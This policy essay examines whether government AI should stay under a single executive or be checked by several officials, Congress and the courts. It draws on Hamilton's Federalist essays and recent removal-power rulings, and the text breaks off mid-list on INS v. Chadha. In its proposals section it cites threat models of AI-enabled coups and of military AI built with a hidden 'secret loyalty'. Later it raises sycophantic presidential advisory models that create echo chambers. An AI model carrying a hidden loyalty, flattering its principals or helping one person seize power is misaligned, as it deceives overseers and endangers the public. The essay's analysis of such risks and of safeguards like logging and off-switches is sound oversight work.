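# Energy in the Executive versus Distributed Control of Government AI

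## Government AI and the checks proposed for it

Government AI means the AI systems that a state uses to make decisions or take action, especially in the military, intelligence, policing, benefits and emergency response. In the US federal government, most of these systems are in the executive branch, under the president and presidential appointees. Several lawyers and AI researchers propose limiting this control so that no single official could direct the most powerful systems alone. Other officials, legislators or courts would have to approve an action, be told about it, or be able to stop it.

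The dispute behind these proposals is much older than AI. Alexander Hamilton used the word "energy" for an executive's capacity to decide and act quickly, steadily and, where needed, secretly, and he thought a single president was the best way to get it. Some constitutional lawyers go further and hold that the president must control all executive power, including by removing officials at will, a view known as the unitary executive. Friction, which is any delay, effort or risk of refusal between an official's order and its execution, limits this energy. Large bureaucracies have always had plenty of friction, and AI may remove much of it.

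### Who directs government AI today

Governments still use AI mostly for office work. In September 2026 the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, an in-house platform that had until then offered Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month the platform had over 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In October 2026 the research center GovAI reported, from a survey of 185 officials, that most government workers were using AI daily for routine tasks and that distrust of its accuracy and security was holding back broader use.

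Some government uses of AI support military force much more directly. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the US raid against Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran.

The rules for government AI come largely from the executive branch itself. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, officials could rescind it at any time, and no specific regulation covers general-purpose AI in the military. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has drawn Congress's attention to this gap. The executive also decides which of its own AI tools count as risky. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that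 the federal personnel agency advised that AI tools for evaluating job applicants likely fall outside the category that requires closer risk management.

Outsiders see little of how government agencies use AI. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so the companies can't easily police what agencies do with their models. Legislatures often lack both the access and the capacity to investigate.

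### The people an order used to pass through

Presidents used to depend entirely on other people to carry out their orders. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that civil servants can slow-roll an order, misinterpret it, quietly resist it, or never find out what the president wanted. He quoted Harry Truman's prediction about Dwight Eisenhower, a general about to become president: "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." In his view, the real constraint on presidents has always been the practical difficulty of getting their orders carried out, whatever the constitutional theory.

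In the military, people's ability to refuse orders can decide whether a country stays a democracy. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something much worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. This limits how far a government can antagonize those services or the part of the population it recruits them from, and it lets the services refuse particular orders.

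A soldier or an official might refuse an order partly out of conscience. Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), adds a legal reason in LawAI's May 2026 article *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Subordinates have their own duty to obey the law but lack many of the legal protections the commander in chief has, so a subordinate who carries out a criminal order may face more legal risk than the person who gave it.

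An AI system has no career or reputation to lose and cannot be sent to prison. It also replaces many people at once. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis program, where 20 people using AI now do work that used to take 2,000. Any of the other 1,980 might have objected or talked to a reporter. As O'Keefe grants, individual officials are sometimes wicked too, but one bad official can do only limited harm, whereas a single AI system could eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies.

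Sources disagree somewhat about how obedient these systems would be. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) see every reason to expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, agencies will end up with systems optimized for obedience to their principals, and so ultimately to the president. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats this outcome as less certain. It predicts real pressure for systems that follow laws and ethical norms as well as instructions, but warns that leaders may still get loyal systems because they hold legitimate authority and can use a crisis to justify haste. In one of its scenarios, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

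The difference affects how much outside checks would have to do, since a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would replace some of the protection that soldiers provided. But on either view, someone has to design refusal into the system and then defend it against the person in charge, which wasn't necessary with human staff.

So far this loss is mostly a forecast. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, which is famously slow at adopting software. But human review can weaken for more ordinary reasons. Agencies need staff to serve as the "human in the loop", the person who checks or approves what an AI system does before it takes effect. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping one "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

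### How AI could enlarge the presidency

Rozenshtein's lecture sets out five mechanisms:

1. Presidents gain broad powers in emergencies, and courts usually defer to them. Emergencies used to end. AI-driven attacks on power grids or banks could keep the threat permanently high, and the US already lives under more than 40 continuing national emergencies.
2. Agencies have never had the staff to pursue every violation, so they choose. Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that they would. Automated surveillance and enforcement could remove the need to choose, and the same statutes would then punish far more people than Congress intended.
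3. The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech. The cost of writing and sending messages did, and AI brings that cost close to zero while tailoring each message to its reader.
4. In national security, AI that even its designers can't fully explain sits inside programs that are already secret. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box".
5. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could act as a "cognitive proxy". Agencies could run every memo past it, and it could supply a presidential opinion on organic labeling or wetlands permits that the president never thought about.

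The first four expand what a president can do, while the fifth concerns control over everyone else in the executive branch. Only the fifth would put the legal theory of the unitary executive into practice, but it is also the least tested. Rozenshtein's real-world example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That use is unsettling, but it falls short of AI applying the president's preferences to millions of decisions.

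O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask more narrowly which existing safeguards implicitly depend on humans doing the government's work. They name four risks. First, unlawful orders would meet less resistance, for the reasons above. Second, fewer scandals would come out, because the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib from people who spoke up, and agencies will want AI systems that keep secrets. Third, government could act so fast and in so coordinated a way that a court has no time to block it, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterwards, which are hard to get from the federal government. Fourth, an AI agent acting online need not show whose agent it is, so the victim of a hack might never trace the hack to an official.

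The same three writers concede that there are "significant benefits to further empowering the president to execute on his policy agenda", and they allow that reasonable people differ on how much bureaucratic friction is a proper check. The concession matters because human friction never separated lawful orders from unlawful ones with any precision. An official who can delay an illegal directive can also delay a lawful one from a president whom voters chose to change things. Rozenshtein, who suggests that friction may be "a feature, not a bug", also expects AI to bring faster service, better compliance and less bias. Advocates of new checks therefore have to show that some deliberate friction, in the right places, works better than the accidental kind.

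### Proposals for distributed control

Forethought's 2025 report starts from the worst case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. Its central rule is that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and it proposes two ways to enforce this. One keeps the existing chain of command and gives each lower-level officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of weapons act together but requires several people to approve their orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones. The second design uses joint authorization, a rule that an action requires the approval of two or more people or bodies. Any person or body whose refusal is enough to stop the action is a veto point.

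Forethought also recommends that militaries buy from several suppliers. A developer could build a system with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the military but obeys someone else. With several suppliers, one compromised product would not be enough for a coup. This protection fails if every supplier uses the same company's AI to design its weapons, so Forethought recommends that the suppliers use different AI developers too.

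The 2026 list shifts the focus from coups to everyday oversight. The proposals include comprehensive logs of government AI use that would legally count as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious behavior to a congressional committee or to something like the secret court that rules on foreign-intelligence surveillance. National security whistleblowers would find it easier to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would get more capacity to examine AI in classified settings. Forethought thinks some of these proposals could pass because Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and provisions face a lower bar when added to those bills. Many of the proposals are cross-branch checks, which let the legislature or the courts approve, learn of or stop executive actions.

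It helps to sort all these proposals by when they act.

Some proposed checks require approval beforehand. O'Keefe's article for LawAI has the most developed example. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for a particular system, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its guardrails, its authorized users and the changes agencies might later make to it. Congress would negotiate and then pass an ordinary law. Testing and narrow AI tools would need no approval. Congress would approve a system once, before deployment, whereas Forethought's joint authorization applies to each order, so the two proposals would cause delay at very different times.

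Other checks only require that somebody be told. Reports to Congress are the familiar example, and they show the weakness of this type of check, because overseers learn only what the officials they oversee choose to write. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials were pleased to have GenAI.mil do the writing. For sensitive matters, the law may require only limited notification, in which a small, named group of overseers is informed.

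A check can also stop an action midway. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, under human control and hard-coded so that it works even if the AI has gone wrong. A court injunction can also stop an action, but only if the judge issues it before the AI has finished.

Another check is review after the fact. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, examined AI at the Small Business Administration and concluded that the agency needed a governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). AI could make such reviews easier because, as Forethought points out, AI systems "think out loud" and create records as they work, which officials do not. But somebody has to keep those records, and *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically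 create federal records* (Graham, 2026) describes guidance under which an agency's use of AI doesn't by itself produce a record that the agency must preserve.

### What the checks cost

Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to its 2026 list that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and adds, "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." In its 2025 report, it also warned that overly cautious rules are burdensome, which makes them easier for a would-be strongman to remove.

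Any check can fail through wrongful approval, which lets an abusive action through, or wrongful refusal, which blocks a legitimate one. The checks also have four inherent drawbacks.

The most obvious drawback of these checks is delay. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the power grid. An American system detects it within 30 milliseconds and has disrupted the attacker's military networks three minutes later, before any officer hears of it. He intends the story as a warning about lost oversight, but a defender of executive energy could use it to show the danger to the grid if the system had to wait for two signatures.

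Checks also increase the risk of leaks, because each additional person who must approve or be told about an action can disclose it. But proponents of checks value some leaks, such as the one that exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

Obstruction is the risk that whoever holds a veto will block everything, whether out of partisanship, to get something else in return, or because they can't decide. O'Keefe acknowledges, as an objection to his own position, that a gridlocked Congress with power over AI deployments could cripple the state's capacity to act. He responds by proposing a new congressional office of AI experts and arguing that the alternative looks worse, and his reply depends mostly on the second point.

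The last drawback is blurred responsibility. When several people decide together, each may feel less obliged to examine the decision carefully, and outsiders find it harder to assign blame for the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Rozenshtein fears a version of it even with one reviewer, who can slide into approving whatever the machine proposes and so sign off on decisions they never really made.

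## Hamilton's case for a single executive, applied to AI

In *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, Hamilton raised versions of four old complaints about shared power: delay, leaks, obstruction and blurred responsibility. The essay is one of 85 that he, James Madison and John Jay published to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. His main target was the executive council, which most states had and whose consent a governor needed before acting. Proposals to make several people approve a government AI's actions would bring back something similar.

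### The argument of Federalist 70

Hamilton's reasoning has four steps:

1. Good government needs energy. A country needs it to repel foreign attacks, apply the laws steadily, protect property and defend liberty against ambition and faction. A feeble executive executes badly, and Hamilton counts a badly executed government as a bad one, whatever its merits in theory.
2. Energy has four ingredients: unity, duration in office, adequate support (chiefly a salary that the legislature can't use as leverage) and competent powers. Federalist 70 deals with unity.
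3. Unity gives an executive decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch. Each additional person weakens all of these.
4. A plural executive hides faults and destroys responsibility.

Hamilton attributes the third step mostly to pride and personal dislike, rather than to the time it takes to read a file. He thought people often oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it, or because they dislike whoever did. Consulting them first can make this worse, because those who object then feel bound in honor to see the plan fail. He grants that the argument applies with less force to a council than to two equal magistrates, but says it still has "considerable weight".

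Hamilton's case had some support in recent experience. George Washington complained during the Revolutionary War about the delays of Congress's committees, and later called the Confederation Congress defective in secrecy. The Supreme Court quotes both complaints in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which lets presidents fire the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will. Roman history supports Hamilton less clearly. Rome's two consuls quarrelled less than his theory predicts, which he attributes partly to their division of work, with one governing at Rome while the other commanded in the provinces. Forethought proposes giving each lower-level officer a separate small group of autonomous weapons. This divides command in a similar way, so much of Hamilton's objection doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to a rule requiring several officers to approve the same order.

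Hamilton says officials can be held responsible through censure or punishment. He thinks censure matters more for elected officials, because they become unworthy of trust far more often than they commit crimes. In his view, a council weakens both, because the governor claims that the council overruled him, the councillors blame the governor, and few citizens will take the trouble to find out who is lying.

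Hamilton also denies that a council would be safer than a single executive. Reformers were suggesting six to twelve members, which he thought was few enough for a cunning leader to unite, and together they would have more influence than any one of them. He adds that one person is easier to watch. Anyone who wants two or three officials to approve military AI orders has to answer this objection, particularly if the same president appointed all of them.

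Hamilton's argument for energy has two limits. He concedes that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Disagreement there promotes deliberation and checks the majority, and it ends once a bill becomes law. In the executive, he thinks, disagreement obstructs a measure from the first step to the last. He also says that energy must be combined with safety, which in a republic requires an executive that depends on the people and is responsible to them. So the essay argues against an executive too weak to function, but doesn't show that more energy is always better.

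Hamilton's concession that legislatures can benefit from slowness matters more for AI than it did in 1788. The executive branch both stops cyberattacks and writes the instructions by which a system will decide a million benefit claims, but writing those instructions is much more like lawmaking. Hamilton's reasoning therefore allows them to be written slowly.

### What his opponents replied

At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Edmund Randolph of Virginia called a single executive the "foetus of Monarchy" and wanted three people instead. Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted the legislature to set the number as circumstances required, because he saw the executive as a means of carrying out the legislature's will. Other delegates worried that three executives would be "a general with three heads" in war. On June 4 the states voted seven to three for a single executive, according to the Congressional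 Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* (2026).

George Mason, another Virginian, later refused to sign the Constitution and made a more practical objection. Without a council, he wrote, a president would lack proper information and advice, and "minions and favorites" would direct him. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought an able council would thwart the president and a weak one would let him avoid responsibility. But a council could supply the advice Mason wanted without having a veto. Hamilton counted New Jersey's governor as a single executive even though the governor could consult a council, because Hamilton thought its resolutions didn't bind the governor.

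Five weeks earlier, Madison had published *The Federalist* 51, the essay that people most often contrast with Hamilton's. He calls dependence on the people the primary control on government but says experience shows the need for "auxiliary precautions". Because officials will try to extend their power, he argues, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", with each branch given the means and the motive to resist the others.

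Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted it split into two chambers, and he thought the weaker executive might need strengthening. If AI frees the executive from the shortages of staff and time that used to limit it, the same reasoning would favor strengthening Congress. This reasoning supports checks between branches but not a council inside the executive.

Hamilton was friendlier to such checks than Federalist 70 alone suggests. In *The Federalist 77*, published that April, he defends the Senate's power to reject the president's nominees, arguing that it would do good while keeping every advantage of leaving the choice to the president alone. Because the president nominates and a whole chamber votes, the public can see who is responsible. It can blame the president for a bad nomination, the Senate for rejecting a good one, and both, in different degrees,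 for confirming a bad one. In New York, by contrast, a council of three to five people made appointments "shut up in a private apartment", and outsiders could not tell who had done what.

O'Keefe's plan, in which the president submits an AI system and Congress votes on it, resembles Senate confirmation. A panel that approves classified orders without recording who proposed or opposed them resembles the New York council. Recording each member's part would make the panel more like Senate confirmation, at least for those with access to the record.

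### The Senate's consent "to displace"

Hamilton made another claim in Federalist 77 that has long troubled admirers of a strong presidency. He wrote that a president would need the Senate's agreement "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. He presented the requirement as an advantage, because a new president couldn't remove every experienced official at once.

Most scholars think Hamilton meant that the Senate would have to agree to removals, and that he either made a mistake or was understating presidential power to win votes. On this view, he soon changed his mind. When the First Congress debated removals in June 1789, he reportedly sent word that "upon more mature reflection" he agreed with Madison that the president could remove officials alone. *Upon More Mature Reflection* (Schmitt, 2026) finds a sincere change plausible, since department heads who owed their jobs partly to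 senators would fit badly with the energetic executive of Hamilton's earlier essays. Schmitt admits that self-interest can't be ruled out, because Hamilton was hoping to become Treasury secretary.

Bailey (2010), in *The Traditional View of Hamilton's Federalist No. 77 and an Unexpected Challenge*, argues that Hamilton meant what he wrote in No. 77 and that his later writings don't show that he changed his mind. Throughout his career, Hamilton wanted steady, expert administration. He said nothing publicly in 1789, and when Thomas Jefferson claimed a broad removal power in 1801, Hamilton apparently criticized him. The report that Hamilton changed his mind comes from a letter by William Loughton Smith, a congressman who opposed presidential removal.

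Tillman proposes in *The Puzzle of Hamilton's Federalist No. 77* that "displace" meant "replace". The sentence would then mean only that the Senate must confirm a successor, which nobody disputes. Dictionaries of the time allow this meaning, and Hamilton's next lines concern swapping one official for another. But Bailey found Hamilton writing in 1775 of officers whom a prince can "displace and change", where "remove" fits better. New Reform Club (2025), the blog where Tillman follows the debate, quotes the historian Ray Raphael dismissing the distinction as "purely legalistic". Hamilton's message also weakens Tillman's reading because, if Smith reported it accurately, Hamilton said he had reconsidered, when he could have said that Congress had misread him.

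The dissent in *Slaughter* uses the sentence to argue that Hamilton saw no conflict between a single president and Senate consent to removals. Just Security's *Lost to History* (2026) goes further and says that nobody in the founding era tied a single executive's accountability to a power to fire at will. The claim is accurate for Federalist 70, which never mentions firing, but Madison and Fisher Ames made that connection in the 1789 debate.

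For government AI, the harm Hamilton wanted to prevent matters more than what he meant by one verb. Replacing officials takes a new administration months or years. If models do much of the work, a president could swap or retrain a single system and, within a day, change how every agency makes decisions. Hamilton's argument for stability is a reason to require outside consent for such a change, even if the president may fire any human official at will.

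### Speed and secrecy when reviewers have AI too

A reviewer has to learn the facts, make a decision and settle any disagreement with the other reviewers. AI could greatly shorten the fact-finding, because a reviewer's own system could read the file, compare it with the law and flag problems while officials are still planning the operation. AI does much less about disagreement, which was Hamilton's main worry, because a senator who resents being left out will probably still resent it after a better briefing.

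Faster government also makes any remaining delay more harmful. An hour of review adds little to an operation that takes a month to prepare, but it would ruin a response needed within three minutes, as in Rozenshtein's power-grid story. Reviewers could let their own AI answer for them, and the two systems might then agree within seconds. But this would remove the human judgment the check was supposed to add, and two systems from the same developer may miss the same problems. Plurality would therefore still slow decisions that people disagree about and decisions needed faster than a person can read, though the delay for routine requests could become very small.

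Hamilton argued that a single executive can keep secrets better because fewer people take part in the decision. But secrecy depends more on how many people know about the decision, and a president acting alone still had to tell everyone who carried out the order. AI reduces the number of people who must be told. Project Maven's reported drop from 2,000 people to 20 gives a sense of how large that reduction could be.

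Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about an operation has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. With 20 people it is 2%, and adding three approvers raises it to only 2.3%. Even if each approver were twenty times as likely to leak as a staff member, the total would be 7.7%. Real leaks aren't independent, and a legislator may have political reasons to talk that an analyst lacks. Still, secrecy mostly requires that few people know, and those people needn't all answer to one executive.

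### Who answers for a model of the president

Rozenshtein's "cognitive proxy", the model of a president's preferences, is the hardest case for Hamilton's argument about responsibility. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most studious president has been able to handle only 20 or 30 major issues, and the proxy would supply a view on everything else. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the proxy's decisions and use his reactions to correct it.

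In theory, this makes responsibility perfect, because no independent-minded official is left to take the blame and the president, the one person the whole nation elected, is responsible for every decision. Rozenshtein lays out this democratic argument himself and calls it the absurd yet logical conclusion of unitary executive theory.

Hamilton's kind of responsibility requires that the public can find out who made a bad decision and that the president expects to be blamed for it. A president who never saw a wetlands permit can say that the model got his views wrong, a modern version of "I was overruled by my council". Reviewing a sample of decisions would help only a little. Suppose the proxy settles 10 million cases a year and the president reviews ten a week, which is 520 a year, or about one in 19,000. If the model mishandles one case in a thousand, 10,000 cases go wrong each year, but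 the president has only about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Presidents don't see what human clerks decide either. In Goldsmith and Rozenshtein's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation from December 2025, Rozenshtein argues that the proxy only has to follow the president's wishes better than the present bureaucracy does. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, doubts that it would. His example is a second US strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Donald Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. The question is whether a model could have known that. Rozenshtein answers that Trump's preferences are unstable, and that a proxy would help most with low-profile decisions that no political appointee is watching.

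Goldsmith also asks what would happen to deliberation, in which agencies bring up facts the president didn't know. Rozenshtein says he doesn't know whether the executive branch needs deliberation. This seems the weakest part of his case, because a perfect copy of a president's existing views would also have the gaps in his knowledge. Goldsmith suggests that a sensible president might have some models learn from a trusted secretary of defense or state instead. That would bring expertise back and leave a named official whom Congress could question about a whole category of decisions.

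In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, expects the bigger change to come from information moving up to the president. He imagines a single system in the Oval Office that advises on the hardest choices, as John F. Kennedy's advisers did in the Cuban missile crisis. The president would see one interface, with separate agents behind it covering State, Defense and Treasury, or tasks such as legal analysis and finding flaws in plans. He prefers several agents because one agent's invented facts needn't spread to the others, and because auditors could tell which agent did what. This design gives even a single executive's tool some internal plurality, though none of the agents has a veto.

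DiNapoli's model would supply the information Mason complained was missing, but it might also recreate the problem of "minions and favorites" he described. DiNapoli warns that a sycophantic model could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Human advisers also flatter, but unlike a model, they can resign in protest.

As long as the president actually makes the decision, Hamilton's condition holds and voters know whom to judge. The danger is that the president will gradually defer to the model. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned, and another 38% would trust AI to decide for them. Justice Department lawyers have concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill, so some duties can't legally pass to a machine, but a signature doesn't prove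 that anyone thought about the question. The president needn't follow the executive branch's own rules on AI, but Congress could refuse to fund the model unless its prompts and outputs are logged. Those logs might show who decided what far better than New York's council did.

Hamilton thought the British king needed a council because nobody could hold the king himself to account, and somebody had to answer for the advice behind his acts. Nobody can usefully censure or punish an AI system either, so the same reasoning supports making named people answer for it. The case for this grows stronger the more the system decides in practice.

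### Whether his safeguards needed people who could refuse

Hamilton never lists refusal by subordinates as a safeguard. In Federalist 77 he relies on elections every four years, impeachment, disqualification from office and criminal prosecution, along with Senate control over the powers he most feared a president would abuse. In Federalist 72 he describes department heads as the president's assistants or deputies, subject to his supervision. A defender of the unitary executive can fairly say that losing bureaucratic resistance removes no safeguard that Hamilton explicitly relied on.

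But these safeguards work only if somebody learns what the president did, and in 1788 any large operation necessarily had human witnesses. Madison came closer than Hamilton to arguing from numbers when he estimated in Federalist 46 that the largest army the country could support, 25,000 to 30,000 men, would face a militia of nearly half a million. Autonomous weapons would undermine that comparison because military strength would depend less on the number of soldiers. So Hamilton's conditions probably depended on human agents, although he had no reason to say so.

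Two of Hamilton's written safeguards have also weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. He expected presidents to be able to seek re-election indefinitely, but the Twenty-Second Amendment now bars a third term, so a second-term president no longer has to worry about re-election. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Holding a president accountable therefore depends more on impeachment, which is slow.

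### Posner and Vermeule's modern case

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a strong executive on practical grounds, without relying on what the founders thought. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) starts from the premise that once a government has taken every measure that improves security without reducing liberty, more security means less liberty. Emergencies make security more valuable, so a rational government will restrict liberty more than it does in peacetime. Posner and Vermeule think the executive should decide how much more, because it has much more information than judges and can act with much more speed and secrecy. They accept that presidents make mistakes, but argue that judges can't reliably tell the mistakes from the sound measures during a crisis, so strict review would do more harm by blocking sound measures than it would prevent by stopping abuses.

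Posner and Vermeule answer the usual objections. Fear may cloud officials' judgment, but it also spurs them to act, and judges feel it too. Emergency powers sometimes outlast the emergency, but Posner and Vermeule find no mechanism that would make this the norm. Majorities may put the burden on minorities during an emergency, but they also do so in normal times.

*The Executive Unbound* (2010) goes further and argues that Madison's system no longer constrains presidents much. Congress can't legislate quickly or precisely enough for a modern state, so it delegates. It gave the executive sweeping new authority after the September 11 attacks and again in the 2008 financial crisis. Courts review executive action late and mostly defer. The main constraint is political, because presidents need public support to govern. This gives them reasons to limit their own power, for example by appointing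 members of the other party or inviting independent inquiries. Posner and Vermeule think Americans fear dictatorship too much, given how rarely wealthy democracies collapse.

Critics dispute several of these steps. Stephen Holmes, another law professor, replies that emergency workers follow protocols because time is short. Richard Pildes (2012), in *Law and the President*, argues that law and politics can't be separated so neatly, because breaking the law is one way a president loses support. Aziz Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive*, thinks Congress and the courts constrain presidents more than the book admits. The House voted down the first bank bailout bill in 2008, and Congress later kept Barack Obama from closing the prison at Guantánamo Bay. The executive also creates part of its own advantage in information. Rozenshtein points out that Congress depends on the executive for the intelligence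 it needs to oversee the executive.

AI strengthens Posner and Vermeule's argument where threats move faster than courts can, but elsewhere it weakens some of their premises. The case for deference rests on the executive's greater expertise, and that advantage would shrink if judges and legislators had capable AI and access to the files. Political restraint requires voters to learn what the government did, which becomes harder if fewer people can leak and if, as Rozenshtein fears, the White House can send each voter a different account of the same scandal. The reassuring record of wealthy democracies comes from a time when seizing power required many people to cooperate.

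Their theory does give a president a reason to accept some checks on government AI. A president who wants the public to trust a military system could invite outside auditors or let officials from the other party approve its most dangerous uses. But these checks are voluntary, so a president who no longer needs that trust can withdraw them just when they would start to matter.

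## Which checks on executive AI the US Constitution allows

A lasting check needs a statute, but the Constitution limits what Congress can put in one. Congress usually can't stop the president from firing the people who carry out the laws, and it can't direct those people except by passing another law. As first drafted, many proposals for controlling government AI break one of these rules, but different wording can often fix the problem.

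### Whom the president may fire

Apart from impeachment, the Constitution doesn't specify how executive officials can be removed. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent required by an 1876 law. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents can't execute the laws alone, so they must be able to choose the people who act for them and remove those they no longer want to be responsible for.

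Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the statute allowed: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the Court ruled unanimously for his estate. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by filling in the details of a law and helped the courts by hearing cases, so its "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work didn't use the president's power. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

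In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted 7 to 1 to uphold protection for the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the attorney general could fire only for good cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked whether the protection kept the president from doing his constitutional job, rather than relying on the "quasi" labels. Later justices were much less willing to accept such protections, and in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down protection for the bureau's director, who ran it alone. That left two exceptions to at-will removal, one for expert commissions like the FTC and one for inferior officers, who have limited duties and work under a more senior official.

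The Supreme Court ended the exception for commissions in *Slaughter*. In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, telling them that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that he could fire them, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to a president. He argued that subordinates exercise the president's power, not their own, and that voters can hold the president responsible for subordinates' actions only if the president can fire them. He thought the First Congress had settled the point in 1789. He then looked at the FTC, which writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Earlier decisions had classified all of this work as executive.

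Under the majority's opinion, Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, for example by investigating and reporting. The majority declined to rule on the judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the text does not address removal and that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. She wrote that accountability to the president matters, but so do stability and impartial administration, and that the elected branches should strike the balance. She also pointed out that a president can defeat a rule reserving seats for both parties by firing everyone from the other party, which matters for any plan to put several people in charge of AI.

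Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the power presidents would gain. Congress had given these agencies the power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed they would be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take them back.

Outside critics have been harsher. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of cherry-picking history and misdescribing precedent, and *A President Unbound* (2026) stresses that Rehnquist explicitly rejected the unitary executive theory in *Morrison*. A later Court may agree with these objections, but anyone drafting an AI law now has to assume that *Slaughter* stands.

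The decision doesn't settle whether Congress can protect inferior officers and civil servants from removal. Precedents going back to 1886 let Congress protect some of them, but at argument the government's lawyer didn't deny that his reasoning would also apply to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) raises another open question, whether a president can directly fire an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. Presidents can also weaken job protection by reclassifying posts as policymaking, and Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that did this to tens of thousands of positions. The people who would test a government model, keep its logs or have the power to shut it down would mostly be inferior officers or career staff, so this uncertainty could matter more for AI than what happens to the commissions.

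The Supreme Court did preserve the independence of one agency, the Federal Reserve, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court held 5 to 4 that the law protecting governors from removal without cause is constitutional, and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. Roberts reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were also free of presidential control. Hamilton, though he championed an energetic executive, wanted the First Bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

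Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to *Slaughter*, and the Court may look for founding-era precedents before it allows others. Such a precedent would be hard to find for a commission on government AI.

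### What Congress can't control by itself

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers of Congress, or a committee, cancel an executive action without passing a law. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his removal because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The attorney general had to report such suspensions to Congress, and either chamber could cancel them. In December 1975 the House cancelled six, including Chadha's, without debate or a recorded vote.

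The Court struck down this power in four steps:

1. The House had performed a legislative act, because its resolution changed the rights and duties of people outside Congress. Before the vote Chadha could stay, and after it the attorney general had to deport him.
2. The Constitution prescribes one procedure for legislative acts. Both chambers must pass the same measure, and the president must have a chance to veto it.
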